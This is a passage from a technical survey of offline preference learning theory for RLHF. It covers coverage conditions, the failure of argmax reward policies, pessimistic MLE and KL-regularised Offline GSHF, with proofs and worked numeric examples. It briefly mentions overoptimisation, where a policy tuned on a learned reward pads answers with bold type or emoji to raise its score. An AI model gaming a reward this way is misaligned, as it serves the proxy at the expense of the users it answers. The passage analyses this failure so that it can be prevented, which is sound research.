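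For linear rewards, D²(x,a) is φ(x,a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x,a), where Σ is now the average of φφᵀ over rated responses instead of being built from feature differences. D²(x,a) averages exactly d over the data, so the all-policy limit D² is at least d. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that a well-designed π0 attains order d, though strictly the design must choose the prompts as well as the responses. For example, if 1% of the data comes from a prompt with a feature that no other prompt has, D² is at least 100 however the learner samples responses.

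For comparisons, Zhan and colleagues define coverage using a ratio of errors in reward differences. The numerator is the average error for a response from π paired with one from the reference distribution, and the denominator is the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The coverage number is the largest value of this ratio over the reward class. For linear rewards, it never exceeds the linear coverage number with the matching v.

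### Density ratios

The remaining definition does not use rewards. If the data come from π0, the single-policy density ratio is the largest value of π⋆(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all prompts and responses, and the all-policy ratio is the largest value when π⋆ can be replaced by any policy in the class. In the earlier example, π0 gave the better of two responses with probability 0.1. The policy that always gives that response has a ratio of 10, and the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5 has a ratio of 4.5.

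A density ratio of C implies coverage in the sense of Zhan and colleagues, with a coverage number of at most √C. For any error function e,

(E_π[e])² ≤ E_π[e²] ≤ C × E_π0[e²],

where the last step holds because π produces no response more than C times as often as π0 does. The converse fails. If the reward has a single feature that equals 1 or −1 on every response, rating any responses at all reveals the weight, even if π0 never produces the ones that π⋆ prefers.

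The averaged version of D² does not fit into this order. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that neither it nor the density ratio bounds the other up to a constant factor. For example, if π⋆ equals π0 and the class allows a separate reward for every prompt and response, the density ratio is 1, but the average of D² equals the number of prompts times the number of responses. The average is this large because the definition chooses the worst pair of reward functions separately for each response before averaging.

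### A failure with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three responses, each with its own weight. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Annotators compare A with B n−1 times and A with C once. The learner limits each estimated reward difference to between −5 and 5.

The likelihood is then a product of two factors, one for the difference between A and B and one for the difference between C and A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins its only comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. If C wins, the likelihood increases with C's advantage over A, so the MLE sets that advantage to the limit of 5. The argmax policy then picks C and loses 1. (If B has won all its comparisons, B and C tie for first, and either choice loses 1.) The expected loss is therefore at least 0.269 for every n.

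The estimation theorem still holds here. The error in the difference between C and A is 6, but this pair makes up only 1/n of the data, so it adds 36/n to the squared error in the norm of Σ, or 0.0036 at n = 10,000. With B as the reference, the coverage number at this n is about 1 for the policy that always picks A and about 100 for the policy that always picks C. C's number grows like √n, which cancels the 1/√n decline in the estimation error. The argmax policy therefore fails even though the data cover the best policy almost perfectly.

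The example keeps the number of comparisons between A and C at one while n grows. If a fixed 1% of comparisons involved C, the failure would become less likely as n grew. But with many possible responses, there will usually be some that annotators have seen only once, and the argmax policy fails if even one bad response among them won its comparison by chance. If ten responses with reward 0 are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.731¹⁰, or about 96%.

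### The four-response theorem

Zhu and colleagues prove that the argmax policy can also fail when the reward is linear with shared features. In their four-response problem, the true weights are θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and the policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
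| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The third feature is always zero, and its weight is included only so that the weights sum to zero. Annotators make n−1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives evidence about the first weight. With probability 0.269 the worse response, a₂, wins that comparison, and the MLE then makes the first weight positive. This puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the argmax policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and gets a reward at least 1 below that of the best response.

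The published proof also requires a condition on the second weight, which it establishes with probability one half and only for n above 500, and so arrives at 0.26 × 0.5 × 1, which exceeds 0.1. The condition is unnecessary because the two rankings above follow from the sign of the first weight alone. The only complication is the learner's limit of 2 on the length of θ, which can reverse that sign when a₁ does far better against a₂ than expected, for example by winning six comparisons out of six. The probability of such a sample never exceeds about 2%. The expected gap is therefore above 0.26 for every n above 1, so the theorem is true as stated, and the failure is worse than it states.

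No annotator sees the best response, a₄. Its density ratio is infinite, but its linear coverage number with v = 0 is √(n/(n−1)), which is nearly 1. (The paper gives n/(n−1), which is the square.) The features of a₄ equal the difference between those of a₁ and a₂, so the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ show how much better a₄ is than a₃. Under the same conditions, a policy based on a lower confidence bound has a gap that shrinks like 1/√n.

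Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem with n between 10 and 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. As n grew, the MLE's error in the Σ norm and the pessimistic policy's gap both shrank, but the argmax policy remained poor. Because the simulation uses the instance built to prove the theorem, it cannot show how often real preference data have this structure. Zhu and colleagues link the failure to the overoptimisation that researchers have measured in language models, which a later section covers.

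### Coverage when responses are long texts

The definitions make very different demands once a response is a whole text.

| Definition | To cover the best policy | To cover every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear features | Compared pairs vary the features that separate its responses from the reference | Compared pairs vary every feature that any string of tokens can change |
| Error ratio D² | Rewards that agree on the data also agree on its responses | Rewards that agree on the data agree on all strings |
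| Density ratio | π0 gives each of its responses a comparable probability | π0 gives every possible string a substantial probability |

All-policy coverage by density ratio is infeasible. There are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses, so π0 assigns at least one of them a probability of 10^−470 or less. The policy that always produces that response has a density ratio of at least 10^470.

The single-policy ratio can also become very large, because it is a product over tokens. If the best policy makes each token of some response 1.1 times as likely as π0 does, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and 5 × 10^20 after 500. Zhan and colleagues show that coverage of C at each step can mean a ratio of C^H over H steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a bounded ratio over whole trajectories and, citing Zhan and colleagues'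 lower bound, treats this as essential. For text, though, there is no difference between covering steps and covering trajectories, because a language model's state is all the text so far, and covering the last state and token means covering the whole response.

With a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of any response under π0 by at most e^(1/β), regardless of the response's length, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues note. This limit is about 7 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 490 million at β = 0.05. It applies only if the comparisons come from π0. When developers use public data with responses from other models, the relevant ratio is between the probabilities under the Gibbs policy and under those models, and that ratio has no upper limit.

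Feature-based coverage is less demanding, because a learner can judge a new text by its similarity to texts in the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If so, a moderate dataset could cover most sensible answers, but an argmax over all strings also includes text far from that surface. The benefit also depends on the reward class. For a network flexible enough to change the reward of one response without affecting any other, D²(x,a) = 1/(ρ(x)π0(a|x)), which is again astronomically large.

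Evidence from practice supports single-policy coverage better than all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues report that best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score, rivals well-tuned PPO in open-ended conversation. No response is more than k times as likely under best-of-k sampling as under π0, so the density ratio is at most k. When k is small, data from π0 therefore cover at least one policy that is competitive in practice, even if they do not cover the best one. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the pessimistic policy can make use of this coverage because it holds against any comparison policy, not only the best. But Zhao, Ye and colleagues also observe that human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible interactions, and that a policy tuned on reward alone may fill its answers with bold type or emoji to raise the learned reward.

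## Pessimism about the learned reward

The argmax policy fails because it selects responses whose rewards the MLE overestimates. A pessimistic learner instead scores each policy by a lower confidence bound on its value, so it chooses a response with little data only if that response's estimated reward is very high. Theorists had already used this idea in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets with observed rewards, and Zhu and colleagues applied it to comparisons. Their pessimistic MLE requires data that cover the best policy rather than every policy.

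### The pessimistic MLE

Let φ̄_π be the mean feature vector of policy π and v the reference vector, as before. The method has four steps.

1. Fit the MLE θ̂ to the comparisons.
2. Form the confidence ellipsoid, which contains every allowed weight vector θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f. The width f is the error bound from the estimation theorem, C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).
3. Score each policy by its worst value within the ellipsoid, S(π) = min_θ θ·(φ̄_π − v).
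4. Return the policy π̂ with the highest score.

By the estimation theorem, the ellipsoid contains the true weights θ⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The minimum in step 3 has a closed form. Write Λ(π) = ‖φ̄_π − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹) for the coverage number of π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving θ a distance f away from θ̂ lowers the value of π by at most f·Λ(π), and one point on the edge of the ellipsoid attains this limit. Hence

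S(π) = θ̂·(φ̄_π − v) − f·Λ(π),

which is the estimated value relative to v, minus a penalty for poor coverage. Strictly, this formula ignores the limits on the length and sum of θ, which can only raise the minimum. The guarantee below holds for either version.

The penalty depends on the policy's average features, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose a policy's responses have a feature value of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and v is zero. An error in that feature's weight overvalues one half as much as it undervalues the other, so it adds nothing to the penalty. A learner could also penalise each response separately and so handle each prompt on its own. The same proof works, but Λ(π) is replaced by the average of the separate coverage numbers, which is never smaller than Λ(π).

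### Why only the best policy needs coverage

Zhu and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ 2f·Λ(π⋆).

Here V is the expected true reward, with no KL term. (The published statement absorbs the 2 into the constant C.) For the proof, let V_v(π) = V(π) − θ⋆·v and split the gap as in the previous section, with the pessimistic score in place of the estimated value:

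V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = [V_v(π⋆) − S(π⋆)] + [S(π⋆) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − V_v(π̂)].

- S(π⋆) − S(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest score.
- S(π̂) − V_v(π̂) is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members.
- V_v(π⋆) − S(π⋆) is at most 2f·Λ(π⋆). The true weights and the worst-case weights for π⋆ both lie within f of θ̂, so they lie within 2f of each other, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives the bound.

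For the argmax policy, the obstacle was how much the learner overestimates the policy it chooses. Pessimism replaces that overestimate with an underestimate, which may be far below the true value of π̂ if the data cover it poorly. This error drops out of the bound because underestimating the chosen policy does not increase its suboptimality.

The proof never uses the fact that π⋆ is the best policy, so V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2f·Λ(π) holds for every policy π. These inequalities all hold whenever the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, so the bound does not worsen with the number of policies. Suppose f = 0.05, the best policy has value 1 and coverage number 100, and another policy has value 0.9 and coverage number 1. Comparing π̂ with the best policy guarantees only that V(π̂) ≥ −9, but comparing it with the other policy guarantees that V(π̂) ≥ 0.8.

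### A matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their result covers all problems in which Σ is invertible and the best policy has a coverage number of at most Λ, with v = 0. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n ≥ CdΛ², there are features for which every method has an expected gap of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem in this class. The pessimistic MLE's bound has the same dependence on Λ, d and n.

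The hard problems have d/3 equally likely prompts, each with three responses. The first response has reward 0, the second has a small positive reward, and the third has a reward either Δ above or Δ below the second's. The learner must work out whether the third is better or worse than the second, separately for each prompt, but the third response appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons (2% at Λ = 10). Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons. No method can reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√m from m noisy comparisons, so if Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), every method guesses wrong on a constant fraction of prompts and loses Δ on each.

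The upper and lower bounds match only if γ is treated as a constant, because the upper bound includes a factor of 1/γ that the lower bound lacks. The printed proof keeps the norm of θ⋆ below 1 by requiring Δ < 1/(6d), which needs n of order d³Λ². The theorem's weaker condition on n is enough if one bounds the rewards instead of the norm of θ⋆.

### The three responses again

In the earlier example, response A has reward 1, and B and C have reward 0. Annotators make n = 100 comparisons, 99 between A and B and one between A and C. Suppose C wins its one comparison, so the MLE puts C's reward 5 above A's, the largest difference the learner allows. Take λ = 0, and let v be the features of A, which appears in every comparison.

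| Response | Estimated reward relative to A | Coverage number | Score at f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about −1 | √(100/99) ≈ 1.005 | −1.6 |
| C | 5 | √100 = 10 | −1.0 |

The penalty on C is about ten times the penalty on B. C's score is 5 − 10f, so the learner chooses A over C whenever f is above 0.5. The MLE's error in the difference between C and A is 6, on 1% of the data, which puts the true weights θ⋆ at least 0.6 from the estimate θ̂. Any ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains θ⋆ is therefore wide enough for the learner to reject C.

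Collecting more comparisons of A with B does not reduce the penalty on C. If annotators have made m comparisons of a response with A, in a dataset of n comparisons, the response's coverage number is √(n/m), and f shrinks like 1/√n. The penalty is therefore proportional to 1/√m, so it depends on the number of comparisons involving that response, not on the size of the dataset.

### The reference policy as a floor

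Changing v does not affect the argmax policy, but it can change the pessimistic policy, because the penalty grows with distance from v. If v is B's feature vector instead of A's, A scores about 1 − 1.005f and B scores 0. At f = 2 the learner then picks B and loses 1, whereas it would pick A if A were the reference. The theorem covers both cases, since A's coverage number is 1.005 when B is the reference and 0 when A is.

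The reference also provides a safety property. Let v be the mean feature vector of some policy π_ref that the learner could choose. The score of π_ref is then exactly zero, so the score of π̂ is at least zero. If the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, that score is also at most V(π̂) − V(π_ref). It follows that

V(π̂) ≥ V(π_ref),

with no error term, however small the dataset. Zhan and colleagues derive this property for general rewards. With the reference distribution they recommend, it means that the learned policy at least matches the data. If the learner has to estimate the reference's average reward from samples, the bound gains a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

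In RLHF, the fine-tuned model π0 is a natural reference, and the property then means that further tuning does not lower the expected true reward. This holds on average over prompts, so the tuned model could still answer medical questions worse if it improved enough on other prompts. A learner can get the same guarantee for every prompt by subtracting π0's mean features for that prompt and applying the penalty to each prompt separately, but the total penalty is then larger. Neither version guarantees an improvement, because the learner may return π0 when the data are uninformative.

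### General reward classes

Zhan and colleagues' method, FREEHAND, extends pessimism to rewards that are not linear. It replaces the ellipsoid with the set described earlier, which contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then chooses the policy that maximises

min_r ( E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ),

where the minimum is over the set and E_ref is the average over the reference distribution. Subtracting E_ref[r] is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

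The proof that the set contains the true reward uses the ratio of a bracket's upper likelihood to the true likelihood. For any fixed bracket from the earlier definition, the expected ratio is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds eN/δ with probability at most δ/N, where N is the number of brackets. By a union bound, the probability that this happens for any bracket is at most δ. So the log-likelihood of the true reward is within log(N/δ) + 1 of the maximum with probability at least 1 − δ.

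Next, every reward function in the set predicts labels almost as the true reward does, with a mean squared difference in label probabilities of order log(N/δ)/n. Finally, the sigmoid has a slope of at least γ, so a small difference in label probabilities means a small difference in rewards, and the mean squared error in reward differences is of order log(N/δ)/(γ²n). The same split of the gap as before then gives a bound of order

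(Λ(π⋆)/γ)·√(log(N/δ)/n),

where Λ(π⋆) is now the coverage number based on error ratios.

This bound grows no faster than √C, where C is the density ratio between the best policy and the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that every method has a worst-case gap of at least order √((C−1)/n) when n is large, so the dependence on C is nearly the best possible. This lower bound is zero at C = 1 because the data then come from the best policy and the learner can copy them.

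They also describe the choice of policy in FREEHAND as computationally hard in general. A later section covers approximations that work with neural networks.

### Conversations and other sequential problems

When annotators compare whole trajectories and the learner knows how actions change the state, the pessimistic MLE changes little. The expected sum of features along a trajectory replaces the mean feature vector of a response. In a conversation, however, the next state includes the user's reply, so the learner must estimate how users respond. Zhan and colleagues add a confidence set for the transition probabilities at each step and score each policy by its worst value over the reward and transition sets. This adds a term to the gap equal to a coverage number for the transitions times a quantity of order H·r_max·√(log(HN_P/δ)/n), where N_P is the largest bracketing number among the transition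 classes. Learning the transitions requires only that the data cover each step separately.

Even with pessimism, learning the reward requires coverage of whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues' proof uses an example that reduces to two steps with two actions, a and b. The data contain only the trajectories ab and ba. One possible reward function gives 1 for each a, and another gives 1 for each b. Under either one, ab and ba both total 1, so each preference label is equally likely to favour either trajectory. The best trajectory is aa or bb, worth 2, but the data cannot show which. Because each could also be worth 0, the pessimistic learner chooses ab or ba and falls 1 short of the best. No other method has a better worst case, because any policy's shortfalls under the two reward functions add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

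Pessimism has a different problem when annotators compare single actions by the total reward each would lead to if every later action were optimal. The learner can use these labels to build a confidence set for the optimal long-run value of each action. But to score a policy pessimistically, it needs a lower bound on that policy's own value, which may be below the optimum. Suppose an opening answer leads to a reward of 10 if the right follow-up comes next and 0 otherwise. The labels may show that the opening's optimal value is 10 without showing which follow-up is right. A learner that scores the opening at 10 may then choose the wrong follow-up and receive nothing, so the proof step that requires S(π̂) to be at most V_v(π̂) fails. Zhu and colleagues can guarantee a good policy in this setting only when the data cover all directions well, in which case the learner does not need pessimism.

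Zhan and colleagues replace pessimism with a margin assumption. In the states that the best policy visits, the chance that another action comes within α of the best one without tying is at most (α/α₀)^b for some positive α₀ and b. The learner estimates the advantage of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, and its gap to the best policy shrinks like n^(−b/(b+2)). If the best action always leads by some fixed amount, b is infinite and the rate is 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n. At b = 1 the rate is n^(−1/3), which is slower. The data must cover the states the best policy visits and, roughly, every action available in them, and the bound is proportional to the number of actions. The result therefore suits problems with few actions much better than problems whose actions are texts.

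Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, recover the reward of each step before planning, so that the learner can bound the value of any policy from below. Their data record the states a person visited and the actions the person took, but no comparisons. They assume dynamic discrete choice, a model from econometrics in which the person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the total reward from that point if the person continues in the same imperfect way, with later rewards discounted by a factor ω between 0 and 1.

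Li, Yang and Wang's method first fits Q to the choices by maximum likelihood. It then estimates each step's reward by subtracting ω times the estimated value of the following state from Q(s,a), and regresses this estimate on the features. Finally, it plans backwards from the last step with a penalty for uncertainty. They prove that data covering the best policy are enough, and that the gap depends on dimension and coverage almost as it would if the learner observed the rewards. But their bound on the squared error in Q includes a factor of H²e^(2H) times the square of the number of actions, and with ten steps (H = 10), e^(2H) alone is about 485 million.

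Li, Yang and Wang also assume that one particular action has Q = 0 in every state, because choices determine Q only up to a constant for each state. This assumption is harmless in a single-response problem, but it matters over several steps if ω is below 1. A person with ω = 0 ignores future rewards and chooses at random between two actions with equal immediate rewards, whether both rewards are 0 or both are 1. Those choices give no evidence about which state is better to reach, so the learner's plan depends on the assumption.

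### What caution costs

A pessimistic learner is guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover, but it competes with all of them and does not need to know in advance which they are. If the best policy has a very large coverage number, the guarantee against it is vacuous. The lower bound and the two-step example show that this happens because the data lack the necessary information, which no other method could recover from the same data.

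A more practical difficulty is choosing the width f. If f is too small, the ellipsoid may exclude the true weights. In the three-response example, f = 0.4 gives response C a score of 1, and the learner chooses it. If f is too large, the learner stays with the reference. With the constant C set to 1 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical formula gives f ≈ 37 at n = 100, and the ellipsoid then contains every reward the learner allows. With response B as the reference, A would not outscore B until n reached about 136,000, although 99 comparisons in which annotators prefer A 73% of the time already leave little doubt that A is better. Most of the excess width comes from using the sigmoid's smallest slope everywhere. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound does not shrink to zero, so neither does the width. An ellipsoid that is too wide still preserves the safety property, so the developer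 gives up improvement but does not end up with something worse than the reference.

Pessimism can also reject responses that are good but rare. Suppose C's true reward is 2 instead of 0, and it wins its one comparison with A. The data are exactly the same as before, so the learner rejects C and forgoes a gain of 1. Whether this is a mistake on average depends on how common such responses are. If a fraction p of once-compared responses are better than A by 1, and the rest are worse by 1, then adopting a response because it won its comparison changes the reward by

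0.731p − 0.269(1 − p)

on average, counting a loss in the comparison as no change. This is positive when p exceeds 27%. In a setting where rare responses are often improvements, the worst-case rule is too cautious. For text the balance probably favours caution, because most possible strings are poor answers.

If the dataset isn't fixed, the learner can reduce the penalty on a promising but rare response by asking annotators to compare it again. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pairs whose feature differences the data cover worst, as measured by the norm weighted by (Σ+λI)⁻¹ that also sets the penalty. In the example, 24 more comparisons of A with C would cut C's penalty to about a fifth of its size.

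## The bandit with a KL penalty

The pessimistic guarantees so far are stated in terms of a policy's expected true reward, V(π), which a deterministic policy can maximise. But developers want a model that samples varied answers, and they penalise it for diverging from π0. Xiong and colleagues therefore replaced V(π) with the regularised value J(π), which developers already use as their objective and which the Gibbs policy maximises. They kept the linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels, and adapted pessimism to J(π).

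### Why the target changed

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the difference with responses that are points in a plane. The reference policy is a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. If each cluster has variance s², multiplying its density by exp(r/β) moves it s²/β to the right and gives more weight to clusters that started further right. When β is large, all the clusters keep substantial weight and stay close to their original positions. As β falls, nearly all the probability goes to the rightmost cluster, which moves right without limit. Bounded rewards would prevent this unlimited movement, but the policy would still concentrate on the highest-reward responses.

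The penalty must measure distance from the fixed model π0. Some policy-gradient methods instead penalise each new policy's distance from the previous one. After T updates with the same reward r, the policy is proportional to π0·exp(Tr/β), which is the Gibbs policy for coefficient β/T. Although each update is small, the reward dominates as T grows, so Xiong and colleagues group these methods with those that optimise the unregularised objective.

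Even with a fixed reference, the tuned policy can move far from π0. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy's divergence from π0 is always less than 1/β, because otherwise its regularised value would be no higher than that of π0, whose penalty is zero. At β = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, the largest possible divergence is about 6.7. They also cite Anthropic's early work, where the divergence during PPO training could exceed 25.

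A developer who cares only about reward can still use a regularised guarantee. If the regularised gap of π̂ is at most ε, then for every policy π

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − β E[KL(π‖π0)] − ε.

For best-of-k sampling, the divergence from π0 is at most log k − (k−1)/k, or about 1.84 at k = 16. At β = 0.1, the expected reward of π̂ is therefore at least that of best-of-16 minus (0.18 + ε). The guarantee can be empty when the comparison policy is more specialised. If π0 gives each token of some 100-token answer probability one half, a policy that always produces that answer has a divergence of about 69, so the bound subtracts 6.9 from a reward that cannot exceed 1.

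### Reverse and forward KL

The reverse divergence KL(π‖π0) averages over the tuned policy's responses, while the forward divergence KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference model's. Suppose a tuned policy copies π0 half the time and otherwise produces gibberish to which π0 gives zero probability. The reverse divergence is infinite, but the forward divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the policy instead drops responses that make up a tenth of π0's probability mass and rescales the rest, the forward divergence is infinite and the reverse divergence is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11.

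Reverse KL therefore protects well against unfamiliar text that the reward model overrates, but less well against lost diversity. The Gibbs policy never drops a response entirely, but at β = 0.1 it can make one up to 22,000 times rarer. Reverse KL is also mathematically more convenient, because the forward-KL maximiser is βπ0(a|x)/(c(x) − r(x,a)), where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one and generally has no closed form.

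### The gap as a divergence

As the derivation of the Gibbs policy showed, the regularised gap of any policy π is

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β E[KL(π‖π⋆)].

The same derivation applies to any reward r. If J_r is the regularised value computed with r, then J_r(π_r) − J_r(π) = β E[KL(π‖π_r)].

The identity holds for every policy. In the earlier two-response example at β = 0.5, the reference policy's divergence from π⋆ is 0.29, so its gap is 0.15. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version for sequential problems and credits it to papers from 2017 and 2020. In that version, the gap is β times the divergence between the policy's and π⋆'s distributions over whole trajectories.

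A policy thus has a gap of at most ε exactly when its divergence from π⋆ is at most ε/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance between the two policies is then at most √(ε/(2β)). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probabilities they assign to any set of responses differ by at most about 0.22 on average over prompts. A small gap in reward without the penalty does not bound this distance, because two policies can earn the same reward with entirely different answers.

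### Splitting the gap into reward errors

The identity does not show how errors in a learned reward affect the policy. For this, Xiong and colleagues compare π̂ with any comparator policy π, using an arbitrary estimated reward r̂. Adding and subtracting r̂ gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r⋆ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] + [J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π̂)],

where the expectations also average over prompts. If π̂ is the Gibbs policy of r̂, the identity applied to r̂ turns the last bracket into −β E[KL(π‖π̂)]. In the unregularised problem, the corresponding bracket is at most zero because the argmax policy maximises the estimated reward. Here it has an exact value.

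The first error term is manageable because the comparator π is fixed, so it is enough for the data to cover π. The second is harder to control because the learner derives both r̂ and π̂ from the same comparisons. Errors in r̂ that would average out under a fixed policy may not do so under π̂, which favours high estimates.

For example, suppose every response has true reward 0 and equal probability under π0, and the estimates are 0.5 too high for half the responses and 0.5 too low for the rest. The average error is zero under π0 but 0.5·tanh(0.5/β) under the Gibbs policy of the estimates, which is 0.12 at β = 2, 0.38 at β = 0.5 and almost 0.5 at β = 0.1. The KL penalty weakens the selection effect that makes the argmax policy fail but does not remove it, and at small β it hardly helps.

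### Offline GSHF

Xiong and colleagues control the second term with pessimism. Their algorithm, Offline GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback), computes the MLE θ̂ from the comparisons and then applies one of two penalties. As before, f is the width of the confidence ellipsoid, v is the reference vector, and Λ(π) = ‖φ̄_π − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹) is the coverage number of π.

Option I penalises the policy as a whole. It returns the policy that maximises

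θ̂·φ̄_π − f·Λ(π) − β E[KL(π‖π0)].

Option II penalises each response. It forms the reward

r̂(x,a) = θ̂·φ(x,a) − f·‖φ(x,a) − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹)

and returns the Gibbs policy of r̂.

For any λ > 0 and any comparator π that is itself the Gibbs policy of an allowed linear reward, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

- Option I: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·Λ(π)
- Option II: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·Λ̄(π) − β E[KL(π‖π̂)].

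Here Λ̄(π) is the average of ‖φ(x,a) − v‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹) over prompts and responses from π.

The proof for Option I uses the three-part split from the previous section, with β E[KL] subtracted from both the true value and the pessimistic score. The KL terms cancel in each difference between the value and the score of the same policy, so the bound is unchanged.

For Option II, the penalty is at least as large as the error in any response's reward relative to v. Hence r̂ is at most r⋆ plus a shift (θ̂ − θ⋆)·v, which is the same for every response and cancels between the two error terms. The second error term is then at most zero, and the first is at most 2f·Λ̄(π). The KL term comes directly from the decomposition.

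### Comparing the two penalties

By Jensen's inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so Λ(π) ≤ Λ̄(π). The difference matters more here than for a deterministic target, because the features of a stochastic policy's responses vary around their mean. If there is a single prompt, both responses in every comparison are drawn from π0, and v is π0's mean feature vector, then Λ(π0) = 0. But in large samples Λ̄(π0) can reach about √(d/2), or about 45 for d = 4,096, and it is close to that limit if the features are roughly Gaussian.

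Option I also keeps the safety property. Setting π = π0 in its bound makes the right-hand side zero, so

V(π̂) ≥ V(π0) + β E[KL(π̂‖π0)].

The tuned policy's reward must therefore rise by at least enough to pay for its drift.

Option II has no such lower bound. Suppose π0 gives probability 1/2 to each of two responses with features 1 and 0, and v = 1/2. Both responses are equally far from v, so their penalties are equal and have no effect on the Gibbs policy. If the first response is truly better by 0.1 but the MLE estimates it to be worse by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 Option II gives it probability 0.27, and the resulting policy's regularised value is 0.034 below π0's. With f = 0.2, which is wide enough to include the true reward difference, Option I stays at π0.

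Option II is more practical because r̂ is an ordinary reward function. A developer can pass it to PPO, which already maximises a reward minus β log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). The penalty in Option I depends on the policy's average over all prompts and responses, so a developer cannot score responses one at a time.

Option I may still be feasible, however. Up to a constant, its penalised objective is the minimum of θ·(φ̄_π − v) − β E[KL(π‖π0)] over weight vectors θ in the ellipsoid, ignoring the other limits on θ, as the closed-form penalty does. By the minimax theorem, the solution is the Gibbs policy for the θ in the ellipsoid that minimises β E[log Z_θ(x)] − θ·v. Finding this θ is a convex problem in d variables. The gradient is φ̄_π − v, where π is the Gibbs policy for the current θ, so each step requires sampling from a newly tuned policy. For a language model, that could mean many rounds of PPO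 instead of one.

### Why the rate stays at 1/ε²

With λ small enough, f is of order √(d/n)/γ. Option I therefore needs on the order of

d·Λ(π⋆)²/(γ²ε²)

comparisons for a regularised gap of at most ε, ignoring the confidence level. Zhao, Ji and colleagues summarise the result as d/ε² under single-policy coverage. The pessimistic MLE has the same rate without a KL penalty.

Single-policy coverage here can be a condition on one direction in feature space. Let z be the difference between the mean features of π⋆ and those of the reference policy that defines v. If Σ ⪰ c·zzᵀ, then Λ(π⋆) ≤ 1/√c, which is 10 for c = 0.01. Xiong and colleagues get √(d/c) because they allow for d non-zero eigenvalues in zzᵀ, which has only one.

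This bound stays of order 1/√n however good the data are, unless v equals the mean features of π⋆. Zhao, Ji and colleagues point out that even the best-covered direction limits how small the coverage number can be. If every feature vector has length at most L, the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most 4L², so with λ = 0 the coverage number is at least ‖φ̄_π⋆ − v‖/(2L).

The coefficient β does not appear in Option I's bound. Since the bound also holds when β is so small that the penalty barely matters, it cannot improve on the unregularised lower bound.

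Zhao, Ji and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the proof, in which the KL terms cancel and the curvature of the divergence goes unused. Zhao, Ye and colleagues show that a similar argument gives a slow rate for a learner without pessimism. They start from the same decomposition and drop the last bracket because π̂ maximises J_r̂. They then bound each of the two error terms separately by C times the average error under π0, where C is the all-policy density ratio. This requires on the order of C²/ε² samples.

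Dropping the bracket is only part of the loss. With π = π⋆, combining the decomposition with the identity for the gap gives

E_π⋆[r⋆ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] = β E[KL(π̂‖π⋆) + KL(π⋆‖π̂)].

For small errors the two divergences are nearly equal, so the two error terms together are only about twice the true gap. Separating the terms loosens the bound more than this factor of two does. The pessimistic proof drops the second term because it is at most zero, even though it nearly cancels the first.

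In the earlier example, with rewards 0 and 1, π0 = (0.9, 0.1) and β = 0.5, suppose r̂ is correct for the worse response and too low for the better one.

| Underestimate | E_π⋆[r⋆ − r̂] | E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] | −β KL(π⋆‖π̂) | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0902 | −0.0710 | −0.0097 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 0.0451 | −0.0402 | −0.0025 | 0.0024 |

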